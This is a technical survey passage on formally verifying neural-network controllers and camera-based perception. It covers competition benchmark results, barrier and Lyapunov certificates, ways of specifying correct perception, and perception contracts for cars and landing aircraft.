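| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Navigation, standard controller | Navigation, robust controller | Quadrotor |
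|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 | 412 seconds | 2 seconds | 33 seconds |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 | 135 seconds | 22 seconds | 3,466 seconds |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 | Not proved | 8 seconds | Undecided |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 | No result | 33 seconds | No result |

The two navigation controllers have the same architecture and satisfy the same property. The developers trained the robust one on sets of states instead of single states, and this alone made CORA's proof about 180 times as fast. As with certified training for image classifiers, the training method can affect how long a proof takes as much as the choice of verifier does.

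Splitting the starting set can compensate for loose bounds, but it can take a long time. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property only for a starting set with ranges one hundredth as wide. One of CORA's 14 proofs, for the pole on a cart, also used a reduced starting set. CORA shrank each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its length, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

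No tool solved the spacecraft-docking benchmark, in which a spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that rises with its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the limit's nonlinear formula. A narrow margin probably also contributes. In the least favourable starting state, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so the degree of satisfaction is only 0.007 before any error has accumulated. JuliaReach found a proof in seven seconds after halving the range of starting speeds, which excludes that state.

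VerticalCAS is a closed-loop system related to the ACAS Xu networks, whose best-known properties cover one advisory at a time. It advises a pilot every second, and the property requires the aircraft's altitude to differ from an intruder's by more than 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds. The pilot can respond to most advisories with any of several accelerations. The original property covers every choice, but the rules let tools assume that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. The second strategy is not necessarily the worst over ten seconds, because a different choice now can lead to different advice later.

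CORA and CROWN-Reach each proved three of the eight VerticalCAS instances and refuted five. Four of these refutations do not show a fault in the network, because no advice could have satisfied the rule. In two of the four, the aircraft may start 129 feet above the intruder while descending at 25.5 feet per second. Even if the pilot immediately applies the strongest upward acceleration, about 10.7 feet per second squared, the separation falls to 99.5 feet after two seconds. In the other two, the aircraft descends faster. The rule also applies regardless of horizontal distance, although the aircraft are at least 15 seconds from meeting throughout the test.

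Verdicts also depend on how the control loop is modeled. The tool immrax assumes that the network updates its command continuously instead of at fixed intervals. Under this assumption, a controller for a single pendulum fails, while the other three tools proved that the same controller succeeds with an update every 0.05 seconds. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues had already noted this discrepancy in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), and another in a benchmark on controlling a rotating body. The 2026 results for the rotating-body benchmark are unclear, because immrax's table lists a refutation but the accompanying text reports a proof.

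A precise common language would prevent some of these ambiguities, but there is no equivalent of VNN-LIB for closed loops. The organisers distribute the networks in standard formats and describe the properties in plain text. The benchmarks were the same in both years, and the results barely changed, except that JuliaReach ran faster.

### Certificates

A certificate replaces the computation of many steps with a condition on one. For an "always" property, the usual certificate is a barrier function B, which assigns a number to each state s. Let N be the controller and E the rule that gives the next state. B must satisfy three conditions:

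- B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state
- if B(s) ≤ 0, then B(E(s, N(s))) ≤ 0

The system starts in the region where B is zero or less, no step leads out of it, and it contains no unsafe state, so the system is safe forever. The region is an inductive invariant, described by a formula.

For the controller that halves its deviation e, B(e) = |e| − 1 works. If |e| is at most 1, the next deviation is at most 0.5 in size. This one calculation covers unlimited time without a chain of enclosures in which errors could accumulate.

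A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it must fall at every step:

for every s in the region other than the target: V(E(s, N(s))) < V(s)

This forces the state towards the target for a continuous system and a continuous V on a closed, bounded region that the system cannot leave.

Both kinds of condition consist of a precondition and a postcondition, so ordinary verifiers can check them. The encoding joins the controller, a model of the system and the certificate into a single network, and the query constrains that network's outputs. The certificate is often a network trained together with the controller.

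Ladner and colleagues describe two benchmarks of this kind. LSNC-ReLU concerns the stability of a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Each of its 80 instances covers a ring of states, c₁ < V(s) < c₂. The rings exclude the target, where V is zero and cannot fall further. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80, proving 68 and refuting 12. No other verifier proved any. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, α,β-CROWN's developers had recently cut the running time on such problems by more than half.

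The second benchmark, cersyve, covers control tasks with two to six state variables. Its query covers the entire bounded state space and requires that the certificate never label a forbidden state as safe and that no step lead out of the safe region. Three verifiers solved all 12 instances, proving six and refuting six. Each task has two certificates, one from initial training and one after further tuning, so the even split may reflect repairs made by the tuning.

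A controller may be safe even if a certificate for it is refuted, because another function might work. For the halving controller, B(e) = e − 1 fails as a barrier against large negative deviations, although the controller never produces one when the deviation starts between −1 and 1. A proof holds only for the equations it uses. In LSNC-ReLU, the quadrotor's equations are a small ReLU network trained to imitate the real ones, so a guarantee for the real equations would require a bound on the difference between the two.

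The 2026 contest also added a benchmark on cruise control with nonlinear conditions, which has no published description so far. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of its 50 instances, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one instance received both verdicts. None of the three verifiers lost points, probably because the contest has a tolerance for counterexamples very close to the boundary.

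### Temporal logic as a training objective

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error to collect a reward. Designers usually write the reward by hand, but they can also derive it from a temporal formula. In 2017, Xiao Li, Cristian-Ioan Vasile and Calin Belta rewarded each complete run according to the degree to which it satisfied such a formula.

Other methods translate the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress. For "first visit A, then B", the automaton records whether the robot has visited A. The network receives this record as an additional input, so it needs no memory of its own. It receives a reward when the automaton reaches its final state.

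Training on a formula does not prove that the network satisfies it, so the trained network still needs verification. Cambridge Yang and colleagues showed in 2022 that if deciding whether a formula holds can take arbitrarily many steps, no learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal network after a fixed amount of experience.

### Exact states as inputs

The controllers in ARCH-COMP 2026 are small, with fewer than a thousand neurons and at most 12 inputs, which come directly from the state of the simulated system. For example, the cruise-control network receives the exact gap to the car in front, whereas a real car has to estimate it, often from a camera image.

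A tool could allow for estimation errors by widening the gap in step 2, say by two metres in each direction. The result would then hold only if the estimate is never off by more than two metres. A radar manufacturer can measure typical errors and state a limit. But a limit for a network that reads camera images would have to hold in every road scene the car may encounter, and someone would first have to define those scenes.

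## Why correct perception is hard to specify

The controllers in the previous section receive exact distances and speeds, so their specifications can refer to those quantities. A network that reads camera images receives only pixels and must first identify what they show. Seshia and colleagues consider it "very hard, if not impossible" to write a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception.

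### Two missing formulas

Suppose a network f has to decide whether a photograph shows a pedestrian. A complete specification would be:

for all x: if V(x), then f(x) = "yes" exactly when P(x)

Here V(x) means that x is an image the camera could record, and P(x) means that x shows a pedestrian, but nobody has a formula for either.

Without V, which restricts the inputs to realistic images, the property would also cover noise, as global robustness does for image classifiers. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) describes how to define realistic images exactly in mathematical terms as an unsolved problem.

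A formula for P that a computer could evaluate on an image would already be a pedestrian detector, and the developer could use it instead of f. Xie, Kersting and Neider make this argument about stop signs in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). A formula would have to capture the position, shape and orientation of every possible stop sign in terms of pixels, and anyone who had it could build a detector without machine learning.

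This objection does not apply to every task. The specification for sorting is also easy to evaluate, but using it to sort would mean trying every possible order, and ten numbers can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. A pedestrian detector has only two possible answers, so a formula for checking answers could be used to find the correct one by checking both.

The argument does not rule out definitions that nobody can evaluate directly. For example, one could define P(x) as "some scene with a visible pedestrian produces the image x". To evaluate this on a photograph, a computer would have to search through all scenes. A verifier can avoid the search by starting from scenes, but its proof then covers only rendered images. Someone also has to decide which scenes contain a visible pedestrian, and people may disagree about a reflection in a shop window, a life-size poster or a single leg visible behind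 a van.

### Labelled images as the specification

A developer might reply that labelled images already define the task. The labels record human judgements about P, and photographs from the right camera are examples of V. Labelled images also support a statistical guarantee. If a network makes no mistakes on n randomly chosen test images, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

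This is probably enough for sorting holiday photographs, but testing for rare and dangerous errors requires far more data. To establish an error rate below one in a million, a developer would need to test the network on about three million images without a single mistake, and the labels would have to be equally reliable. Even simple datasets contain doubtful labels. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) shows a handwritten digit from the MNIST test set that is labelled 7 but looks like a 1.

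A labelled dataset, written as a formula, only requires f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for a finite list of images. A network could satisfy this formula by memorising the list and answering "no" to everything else. Verification researchers therefore usually require each label to hold for all inputs close to its image as well, a practice that Geng and colleagues call "data as specification".

In a test on MNIST, the ranges of allowed pixel changes around the training images covered 0% of the test images. Even the two most similar images of each digit differ by clearly more than 0.05 in some pixel, and 0.05 was the largest change that the 2021 verification contest allowed on this dataset. Wider ranges soon include images that the network misclassifies. In one example, changing a training image of a 1 by at most 0.2 per pixel made the network classify it as an 8. This was the closest training image to a particular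 test image of a 1, but the distance between the two was much larger than 0.2. Networks with certified training can tolerate changes of 0.3, but two handwritten digits usually differ by more than that wherever one has ink and the other does not.

Labelled data can therefore measure a network's performance, but a proof about new images needs some further rule for extending the labels to them.

### What "robust detection" means

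Choosing the postcondition can be difficult even for small changes to one labelled image. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes a contest benchmark based on YOLO, a family of networks that find objects in a picture and draw a box around each. The benchmark uses a modified YOLOv2 with a much smaller main network. This model takes images of 52 × 52 pixels and proposes five boxes for each cell of a 13 × 13 grid, or 845 boxes in all. Each box comes with 25 numbers for its position, confidence and class.

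The designers, who also develop the verifier α,β-CROWN, had to decide which of these 21,125 numbers matter. They require at least one box to keep predicting the same object with enough confidence. For an object of class c, this could be written as:

for all permitted changes δ, there is a box b with conf_b(x + δ) > τ and class_b(x + δ) = c

A counterexample must make every box fail at once, so the property is much weaker than requiring each box to stay the same. It allows any number of false boxes, such as a pedestrian in an empty lane. If the picture shows two pedestrians, the property can still hold when the detector misses one of them. The published description also sets no limit on how far the remaining box may move.

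Another gap is that the benchmark's property covers only the network's raw outputs, which other software normally filters. When several boxes overlap, this software keeps the most confident one and deletes the others. If it compares boxes of different classes, it could keep a confident false box and delete the only correct one.

Stricter definitions are possible, but each requires a choice about which errors to accept. A common way to compare two boxes is to divide the area they share by the total area they cover. If a 10 × 10 pixel box moves sideways by two pixels, the ratio is 80/120, or about 0.67. Whether this is acceptable depends on the application. A braking system must determine whether the pedestrian is in the car's path, while a system that counts visitors needs the right number of boxes. The choice is easier to justify when it follows from requirements on the whole system.

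### A second network as the definition

Xie and colleagues propose using another network in place of the missing formula. Suppose f controls a car and g is a separately trained detector of stop signs. The rule that the car must slow down for stop signs becomes:

for all x: if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

The verifier searches for a single image on which g outputs "yes" and f does not decelerate. This resembles a comparison between two copies of one network, and Xie and colleagues needed only modest changes to the verifier Marabou to support it.

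A network can also replace V. An autoencoder compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers and tries to reconstruct it. Because it is trained only on real images, it usually reconstructs them better than noise. The precondition can therefore require the reconstruction to be close to x. When Xie and colleagues checked a digit classifier's confidence without this condition, the counterexamples were often random noise, and none looked close to a real digit. With the condition, the counterexamples they show look much more like digits.

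The driving rule is only an illustration. The experiments tested three simpler properties of networks for handwritten digits and traffic signs. One required the main classifier to name a class whenever a specialised detector recognised it. The experiments covered 2,200 problems, but the largest networks had three hidden layers of 35 neurons each, and the traffic sign images measured only 16 × 16 pixels. For the digits, the verifier found a counterexample to every property, apart from one timeout. For the traffic signs, it proved the detector property in every case and refuted the other two.

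Xie and colleagues attribute the successful proofs to the low resolution. The proofs may instead have succeeded because the detectors never output "yes", in which case the property would hold for any classifier. Otherwise, two separately trained networks are unlikely to agree in this way over the entire input space, including noise. Xie and colleagues do not report the networks' accuracy.

A genuine proof would guarantee that f misses a stop sign only if g misses it too, so if g misses 2% of the stop signs on a road, f misses at most 2%. But both networks may miss the same signs, such as those half covered in snow. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data, preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators could provide reference networks. A counterexample is harder to interpret, because g may have mistaken a red balloon for a stop sign.

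Installing g in the car alongside f is often a simpler way to get the same guarantee, since a g small enough to verify is probably small enough to install. A car that slows down whenever either f or g signals it to satisfies the rule by construction, although it may brake unnecessarily when g is wrong. Proving the rule therefore seems most useful to a regulator who has to judge f as delivered.

### Concepts from a vision-language model

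Mangal and colleagues write specifications in terms of concepts such as "wheels" and "ears". They use CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, which turns both pictures and texts into lists of 512 numbers. The list for a picture points in a similar direction to the list for a fitting caption. One of their rules is:

for all x in B: if class(f(x)) = truck, then strength(wheels, x) > strength(ears, x)

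B is the set of inputs that the rule covers. The strength of a concept is the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and the average vector of several captions about the concept, such as "a photo of a metallic object". Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Verifying CLIP together with the classifier would take too much computation, so Mangal and colleagues proceed as follows:

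1. They split the classifier, a ResNet18 network, into an encoder that turns an image into 512 numbers and a final layer that turns these into scores for ten classes.
2. They fit a linear map, plus a constant, from the encoder's numbers to CLIP's.
3. They leave out the encoder and let its 512 outputs vary within a box, which they build from the values that images of one class produce.
4. A solver searches the box for a point where the final layer answers "truck" but "ears" is stronger than "wheels".

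The constraints are linear, so the solver takes only a few seconds. The dataset has labels for 18 attributes, from which Mangal and colleagues derived 522 comparisons, including 72 for trucks. They attempted to verify only comparisons that held for over 95% of the training images.

Even so, Mangal and colleagues found that the rules held only in small regions. They divided the truck and car images into 21 groups with similar neuron activity and built a box around each group. Every comparison held in three of the boxes, but each of those contained only one point. They attribute many of the violations in the other boxes to noise in the boxes. Like the boxes around sentences, these boxes can contain combinations of numbers that no real input produces.

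Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs are sound only relative to CLIP's interpretation of the concepts. The linear map from the classifier's internal representation into CLIP's space can also carry over the classifier's mistakes. In one example, the classifier mistook a plane for a ship, while CLIP recognised the plane from the photograph. But when Mangal and colleagues mapped the classifier's representation into CLIP's space, the result was also "ship". A rule that requires ship-like concepts for the answer "ship" could therefore hold for this photograph of a plane. Such a rule can detect an answer that conflicts with the network's internal representation, but not a mistake in the representation itself.

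### Patterns of active neurons

In their 2022 paper, Geng and colleagues take the specification from inside the network under test. For each class, they list the neurons that are active on at least a share δ of the training images and those that are inactive on at least that share. An image follows the pattern if every neuron on the first list is active and every neuron on the second is inactive. The property is:

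for all x: if x follows the pattern of class c, then class(f(x)) = c

The pattern does not limit the distance between pixels, so it can cover images that look quite different. The table shows how many test images follow the pattern for the digit 1. The test set has 1,135 images of this digit.

| δ | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
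| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

Lowering δ adds neurons to the lists and makes the pattern stricter. At δ = 0.99, Marabou proved the property for the entire input space, so the proof covers 84% of the test images of the digit 1. At δ = 1.00, the pattern covers 99% of them, but Marabou found counterexamples.

A specification can also combine a pattern with a range around an image. Geng and colleagues used a pattern with δ = 0.90 on seven CIFAR-10 images with known counterexamples, and verified three of them for changes of up to 0.12 per pixel, ten times the original bound. This does not make the network more robust, because the pattern only removes the counterexamples from the precondition, and a camera or an attacker could still produce them.

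In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) try to cover more inputs by shortening the patterns. Their basic method drops one neuron at a time and keeps the change if the proof still succeeds. In one example, an ACAS Xu network should advise "weak left" throughout a region. Ranges around three reference points cover 4.23% of the region, a pattern shared by the same points covers 10.61%, and a shortened pattern learned from the whole region covers 32.43%. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, they could only estimate which neurons matter, because verification was still impractical.

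The loan network shows the main weakness of this approach. It approves exactly the applicants with the pattern "h1 active, h2 inactive", so the pattern only restates the network's decision in terms of its neurons. The proof that everyone with this pattern gets the loan is therefore trivial, and it covers all approved applicants, including applicant A, whom the bank should have refused.

Running the network on a new image already gives its answer, so a proof that the pattern leads to this answer adds little. It would be more useful to know that images with the pattern usually show the digit the network predicts. None of the 959 test images that follow the pattern at δ = 0.99 shows another digit, which suggests an error rate below about 0.3% for such images. But this estimate comes from labelled data and would be the same without the proof.

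### Changes that people tolerate

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human performance as the standard. If a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the network's either. The study covered eight changes, including frost, blur, noise and lower contrast.

To compare these changes, they use Δv, a measure of visual change based on earlier research into how people perceive image quality. It is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture, and it approaches 1 as the picture loses the information a viewer could use. About 2,000 participants saw each image for 0.2 seconds and decided whether it contained a car. For every type of change, five people judged each of 1,000 altered images, giving 40,000 judgements in total. The same number of judgements on the original images served as a baseline.

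From these data, Hu and colleagues estimated the value t at which human accuracy starts to fall significantly. On ImageNet photographs, t was 0.98 for blur, 0.84 for frost, 0.77 for contrast and 0.48 for random changes of colour. The requirement for a network is:

accuracy on altered images with Δv ≤ t is at least the accuracy on the originals

A second requirement compares the network's answers before and after the change, so it needs no labels. Both requirements concern averages over many images, and Hu and colleagues checked them by sampling. The results are therefore weaker than a proof for every image, but they cover changes far larger than the usual pixel bounds allow.

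None of the 13 classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of one classifier fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under contrast changes. The ImageNet classifiers came much closer to meeting the requirements, losing at most about half a percentage point of accuracy.

The statistical test partly explains these failures. For ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, noise reduced accuracy by 0.45 percentage points, and the standard deviation of this estimate was 0.61 points. With that much uncertainty, the network could pass only if it were about one point more accurate on noisy images than on the originals. That would require a score above 100%, because it recognised 99.5% of the originals correctly.

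The thresholds also apply only to the task and images in the experiment. For frost, t was 0.84 on ImageNet but 0.61 on the smaller CIFAR-10 images, so a developer of a pedestrian detector would need new experiments. Human performance may not be the right standard for every system. Drivers often overlook pedestrians at night, and we could expect a car with an infrared camera to do better.

### Consistency between frames

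A video allows checks that need no labels at all. In 2018 Adel Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic, which extends temporal logic to the objects that a detector reports in each frame. A typical rule could be:

for every frame and every object o: if the detector reports o as a cyclist with confidence above 0.7, it must report o as a cyclist with confidence above 0.6 in each of the next five frames

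Suppose the detector's confidence in a cyclist is 0.82, 0.80, 0.31 and 0.79 in four successive frames. The third frame breaks the rule that a cyclist cannot vanish for a fraction of a second and then return, so we can detect the error without labeling the video.

Mohammad Hekmatnejad and colleagues later added spatial relations in Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, so a formula can require, for example, that an object's box overlap with its box in the previous frame. Both groups use their formulas to check recorded detections. A proof for all possible videos would again need a formula for valid inputs, which would now have to describe how a scene can change from one frame to the next.

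The rules also depend on a tracking program that decides which boxes in different frames belong to the same object. If it confuses two cyclists, it can create a false violation or hide a real one. The rules need exceptions for objects that leave the picture or pass behind a van, and the system has to recognise these situations from the same images.

Consistency is also easier to achieve than correctness. A detector can mistake a poster for a pedestrian in every frame without breaking the rule. It can also miss a real pedestrian throughout the video, because the rule applies only to objects that the detector has reported.

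## Perception requirements derived from the whole system

Nobody can write a formula for "this image shows a pedestrian", but engineers can write one for a car that must not hit anything. For the emergency braking system that Seshia and colleagues use as their example, the requirement in signal temporal logic is:

□(the car is moving → dist(car, obstacle) > Δ)

where Δ is the minimum safe distance. The formula refers to positions and speeds instead of pixels. A car that never moves satisfies it, so a manufacturer would also need a requirement that limits unnecessary braking. The remaining problem is to work out how well the network must perform for the car to meet these requirements.

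### Searching where the detector matters

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, search for failures of such a system instead of trying to prove that there are none. Because there are far too many possible pictures to try, their method begins without them:

1. Replace the detector with a perfect one. Simulate the car from many combinations of initial speed and distance, and record which are safe.
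2. Replace the detector with one that is always wrong, and simulate again.
3. Keep the combinations that are safe with the perfect detector but unsafe with the wrong one. In this "region of uncertainty", safety depends on the detector.
4. Generate pictures that match situations in this region, and run the real network on them to find mistakes.
5. Simulate the whole system with these mistakes to see which of them cause a crash.

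Combinations that are unsafe even with a perfect detector point to a fault elsewhere in the car.

In the main experiment, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 40 miles per hour from up to 60 metres away. The requirement is only that they never collide, which is weaker than keeping a minimum distance. Radar measures the distance within 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relies on an image classifier to put the car into a warning mode, so the search can ignore initial distances below 30 metres.

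The generated pictures show a vehicle on a desert road and vary only its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. Dreossi and colleagues tried 1,000 combinations on each of two classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3. AlexNet tended to miss vehicles in the middle of the road. With the vehicle there in a dark picture, the simulated car crashed when it started 40 metres away at 25 miles per hour, 45 metres away at 27, and 56 metres away at 31. When they moved the vehicle to the side, the car stayed at least 9 metres from it in the second case and 12 metres in the third.

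Other mistakes were harmless. Inception-v3 missed a vehicle in one isolated picture, but the vehicle was less than five metres away, where the system does not use the classifier.

The classifier may not be the only cause of the crashes. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour can stop within 30 metres by braking gently, at about 2 metres per second squared. Since the radar should detect the vehicle at 30 metres, the first crash probably also reflects a weakness in the braking logic or the simulation. An engineer might be able to fix that weakness without retraining the network.

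A second experiment used a driving simulator with cows on the road and skipped the first three steps. The network classified 95% of its validation images correctly, but most of the misclassified images the search found led to a collision.

The method can miss failures because an always-wrong detector is not necessarily the worst one. A detector that alternates between right and wrong answers might make the controller brake and release repeatedly, causing a crash that neither an always-right nor an always-wrong detector would cause. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that the same decomposition could support a proof if a verifier covered the whole region of uncertainty. Such a proof would also have to rule out these mixed cases.

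Seshia, Dreossi and colleagues describe the resulting constraints as guidance on where to look for counterexamples, not as a specification of the network. The region shows where the detector matters, but not how accurate it must be there.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract supplies this missing bound for networks that estimate a quantity, such as a distance. Sayan Mitra, Chiao Hsieh, Angello Astorga and colleagues at the University of Illinois developed the idea.

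Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second towards an obstacle and must stay more than 5 metres away from it. When the estimated distance is 20 metres or less, the car brakes to a stop at 5 metres per second squared, which takes 10 metres, so it must start braking with more than 15 metres left. If the network produces an estimate every metre, one of them comes when the true distance is between 15 and 16 metres, and the car is safe if that estimate is at most 20. The network may therefore overestimate the distance by up to 4 metres at this point or underestimate it by any amount, while any estimate is safe at 50 metres.

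In general, let x be the true state of the system, e the conditions in its environment, such as light and weather, and h(x, e) the network's estimate from the resulting image. A contract M assigns a set of acceptable estimates to each state. It must meet two conditions:

- conformance: for all x and e, h(x, e) ∈ M(x)
- correctness: if the controller always receives an estimate in M(x), the system meets its requirement

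Together, correctness and conformance imply that the real system meets its requirement. Correctness does not involve images, so the usual methods for closed loops can prove it. Conformance does involve images, and *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) argues that it can only be tested, not proved, because no formal specification defines which images correspond to which true state.

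The main example is an electric vehicle in a lane 4 metres wide. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings, from which the system estimates the vehicle's distance from the centre and its heading. The vehicle is safe if its deviation, which combines the two, never grows beyond a small tolerance. A learning program proposes a contract that accepts all the safe estimates in the training data. A solver then searches for an estimate that the contract accepts but that would break the safety rule. If it finds one, the learning program adds it as a negative example and proposes a new contract.

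One of the resulting contracts, for a particular region of positions and headings, is:

if y + θ + d + ψ ≥ 0.163, then y + θ − ψ ≥ 0.859 and y + θ + d + ψ < 0.415; otherwise θ + ψ < 0.132

Here y is the true distance from the centre in metres and θ is the true heading in radians. The estimates d and ψ have the opposite sign, so perfect estimates are d = −y and ψ = −θ. The sum y + θ + d + ψ is therefore the combined error.

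One example is a vehicle with y = 0.9 and θ = 0.1, which is heading away from the centre and whose state we assume lies in the region. If the heading estimate is correct, the contract accepts a position estimate that understates the deviation by up to just under 0.415 metres or overstates it by any amount. If the position estimate is correct, the contract rejects a heading error of 0.15 radians but accepts one of 0.17. This is odd but not dangerous, since a contract may reject safe estimates as long as it accepts no unsafe ones. Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such formulas by hand.

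The proof of correctness has a small gap. Because of rounding and approximation, the solver sometimes returns only false counterexamples, which the contract already excludes. Astorga and colleagues accept the contract in these cases, but acknowledge that this is not strictly a proof.

The earlier paper *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured how often LaneNet's estimates stay within such bounds. The researchers divided the vehicle's positions and headings into up to 160 cells. For each cell, they computed the largest error around the network's typical estimate that the controller could tolerate, then counted how many estimates from at least 300 simulated images fell within this bound. With the finest division, more than 90% of the estimates did so in several cells. For a cell with 300 images, the true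 share is, with 90% confidence, at most about six percentage points below the measured share.

The share was close to zero for vehicles near the centre of the lane. A perfectly centred vehicle can only move away from the centre, so a rule that forbids any increase in deviation tolerates almost no error there. A looser safety rule removed this problem. The share remained low for vehicles near the edge that were heading outwards, where errors are dangerous.

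Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading these shares as probabilities that the vehicle is safe. They sampled positions and conditions uniformly, but a real vehicle would encounter some more often than others.

### Contracts for landing an aircraft

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. A network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation estimates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The approach starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point, and the aircraft must stay within a series of shrinking boxes. The environment has two parameters, the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

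The method searches for conditions in which the landing is safe:

1. Sample states and lighting conditions, and fit a contract that contains a chosen share of the network's estimates.
2. Compute every state the aircraft could reach if its estimates stay within the contract.
3. If all these states lie inside the boxes, stop. The contract is correct.
4. If they lie entirely outside at some moment, report the starting states and conditions as a counterexample.
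5. Otherwise, split the set of starting states, remove lighting conditions that cause large errors, and repeat.

Li and colleagues wanted the contract to contain at least 90% of all estimates. The method needs n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) samples to limit the sampling error to ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this gives about 34,500, and they used 40,000. After 12 rounds of refinement, the contract contained 92.4% of the sampled estimates, and the computed states stayed inside the boxes.

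All 30 simulated landings under the remaining conditions were safe. Eight out of ten landings failed under the conditions that the method had removed. The removed conditions included one that might have seemed harmless, with normal ambient light but a sun angle that caused glare on the runway.

The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest, because it applies only if every estimate during a landing stays within the contract. In the 30 safe landings, 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates did, leaving an average of 14 violations per landing. The guarantee therefore did not apply to a typical landing. For a racing drone with less reliable perception, Li and colleagues lowered the target to 70%.

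*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends contracts from keeping a system safe to making it settle at a target. A Lyapunov function must decrease for every estimate that the contract accepts. Li, Ji and colleagues again use the contracts to find the conditions in which automated landing works, with images from both a simulator and Google Earth.

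### Contracts at runtime

A moving car cannot check its contract directly, because it does not know the true state. It can use the contract in reverse. Given an estimate y, the possible true states are

M⁻¹(y) = {x | y ∈ M(x)}

*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) proposed a similar map from an estimate to its possible error, which the controller could use to compensate.

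In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) make the controller act on the most dangerous state that could have produced the perception system's estimate. For example, if an estimate of 30 metres in fog could come from any true distance between 22 and 34 metres, the car behaves as if the distance were 22. They tested this in simulation on 45 cruise-control scenarios in which the original system, using YOLO and LaneNet, had violated its safety requirement. The correction made 33 of them safe and increased the average completion time by 2.8%.

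They suggest that the other 12 may have failed because the set of possible states did not always contain the true state. They use another neural network to learn this set from data, so the correction depends on a component with the same basic weakness as the one it corrects.

### A generated taxiway

Another option is to replace the camera with a model that a verifier can analyse. Sydney Katz and colleagues did this for a network that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. They trained a generative network to produce the camera image from the aircraft's state and connected it to the controller. As with the generators for slanted digits and road images, the combined network has only a few inputs.

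*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes the version in the LinearizeNN benchmark. It has about 203,000 parameters and four inputs: the aircraft's distance p from the centre line, its heading error θ, and two latent numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the environment. If x is the list of inputs and y the output, each query checks that

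Ax + b + l ≤ y ≤ Ax + b + u

within a small region, where A and b define a linear model and l and u are error limits. Once a verifier has proved this for all the regions, the linear models and their error limits can replace the network in an analysis of the aircraft's motion. That analysis then involves no images or neural networks.

As with other generators, the guarantee does not cover anything the generator never learned to produce, such as a shadow or a patch of snow.

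Modeling the camera with a formula avoids this dependence on training data. In 2022 Santa Cruz and Shoukry encoded the geometry of a camera for an aircraft landing system and verified it together with the controller. Its 16 × 16-pixel black-and-white images were the largest that Hsieh and colleagues knew of in any case study of this kind. Li and colleagues consider the guarantees strong, but note that the method requires expertise and is specific to one application.

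In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) construct a map from states to images that a verifier can bound, and use it to enclose all the states a camera-based controller can reach. They prove that these enclosures are sound for the geometric changes they model.

### Probabilities of perception errors

In 2023, Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed a taxiing system by replacing the camera and network with a probabilistic summary. For each true state, the summary gives the probability of each possible estimate, and researchers can measure these probabilities on labelled images. Combining the summary with simple models of the controller and the aircraft gives a Markov chain, a system that moves between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities.

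Suppose an aircraft is either at the centre of the taxiway or near its edge. At the centre, a wrong estimate from the network (probability 10%) moves it to the edge. At the edge, a correct estimate (95%) brings it back to the centre and a wrong one (5%) takes it off the taxiway. An aircraft that starts at the centre has about a 36% probability of leaving the taxiway within 100 steps, so even a 5% error rate at the edge is far too high. An engineer can vary these numbers to find how accurate the network must be in each state.

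This calculation assumes that an error at one step does not make an error at the next step more likely. In practice, the shadow that causes the first error is often still visible in the next image. If this raises the error rate at the edge from 5% to 50%, the aircraft has a 99% probability of leaving the taxiway within 100 steps. Measuring the error rate on unrelated photographs would not reveal this problem.

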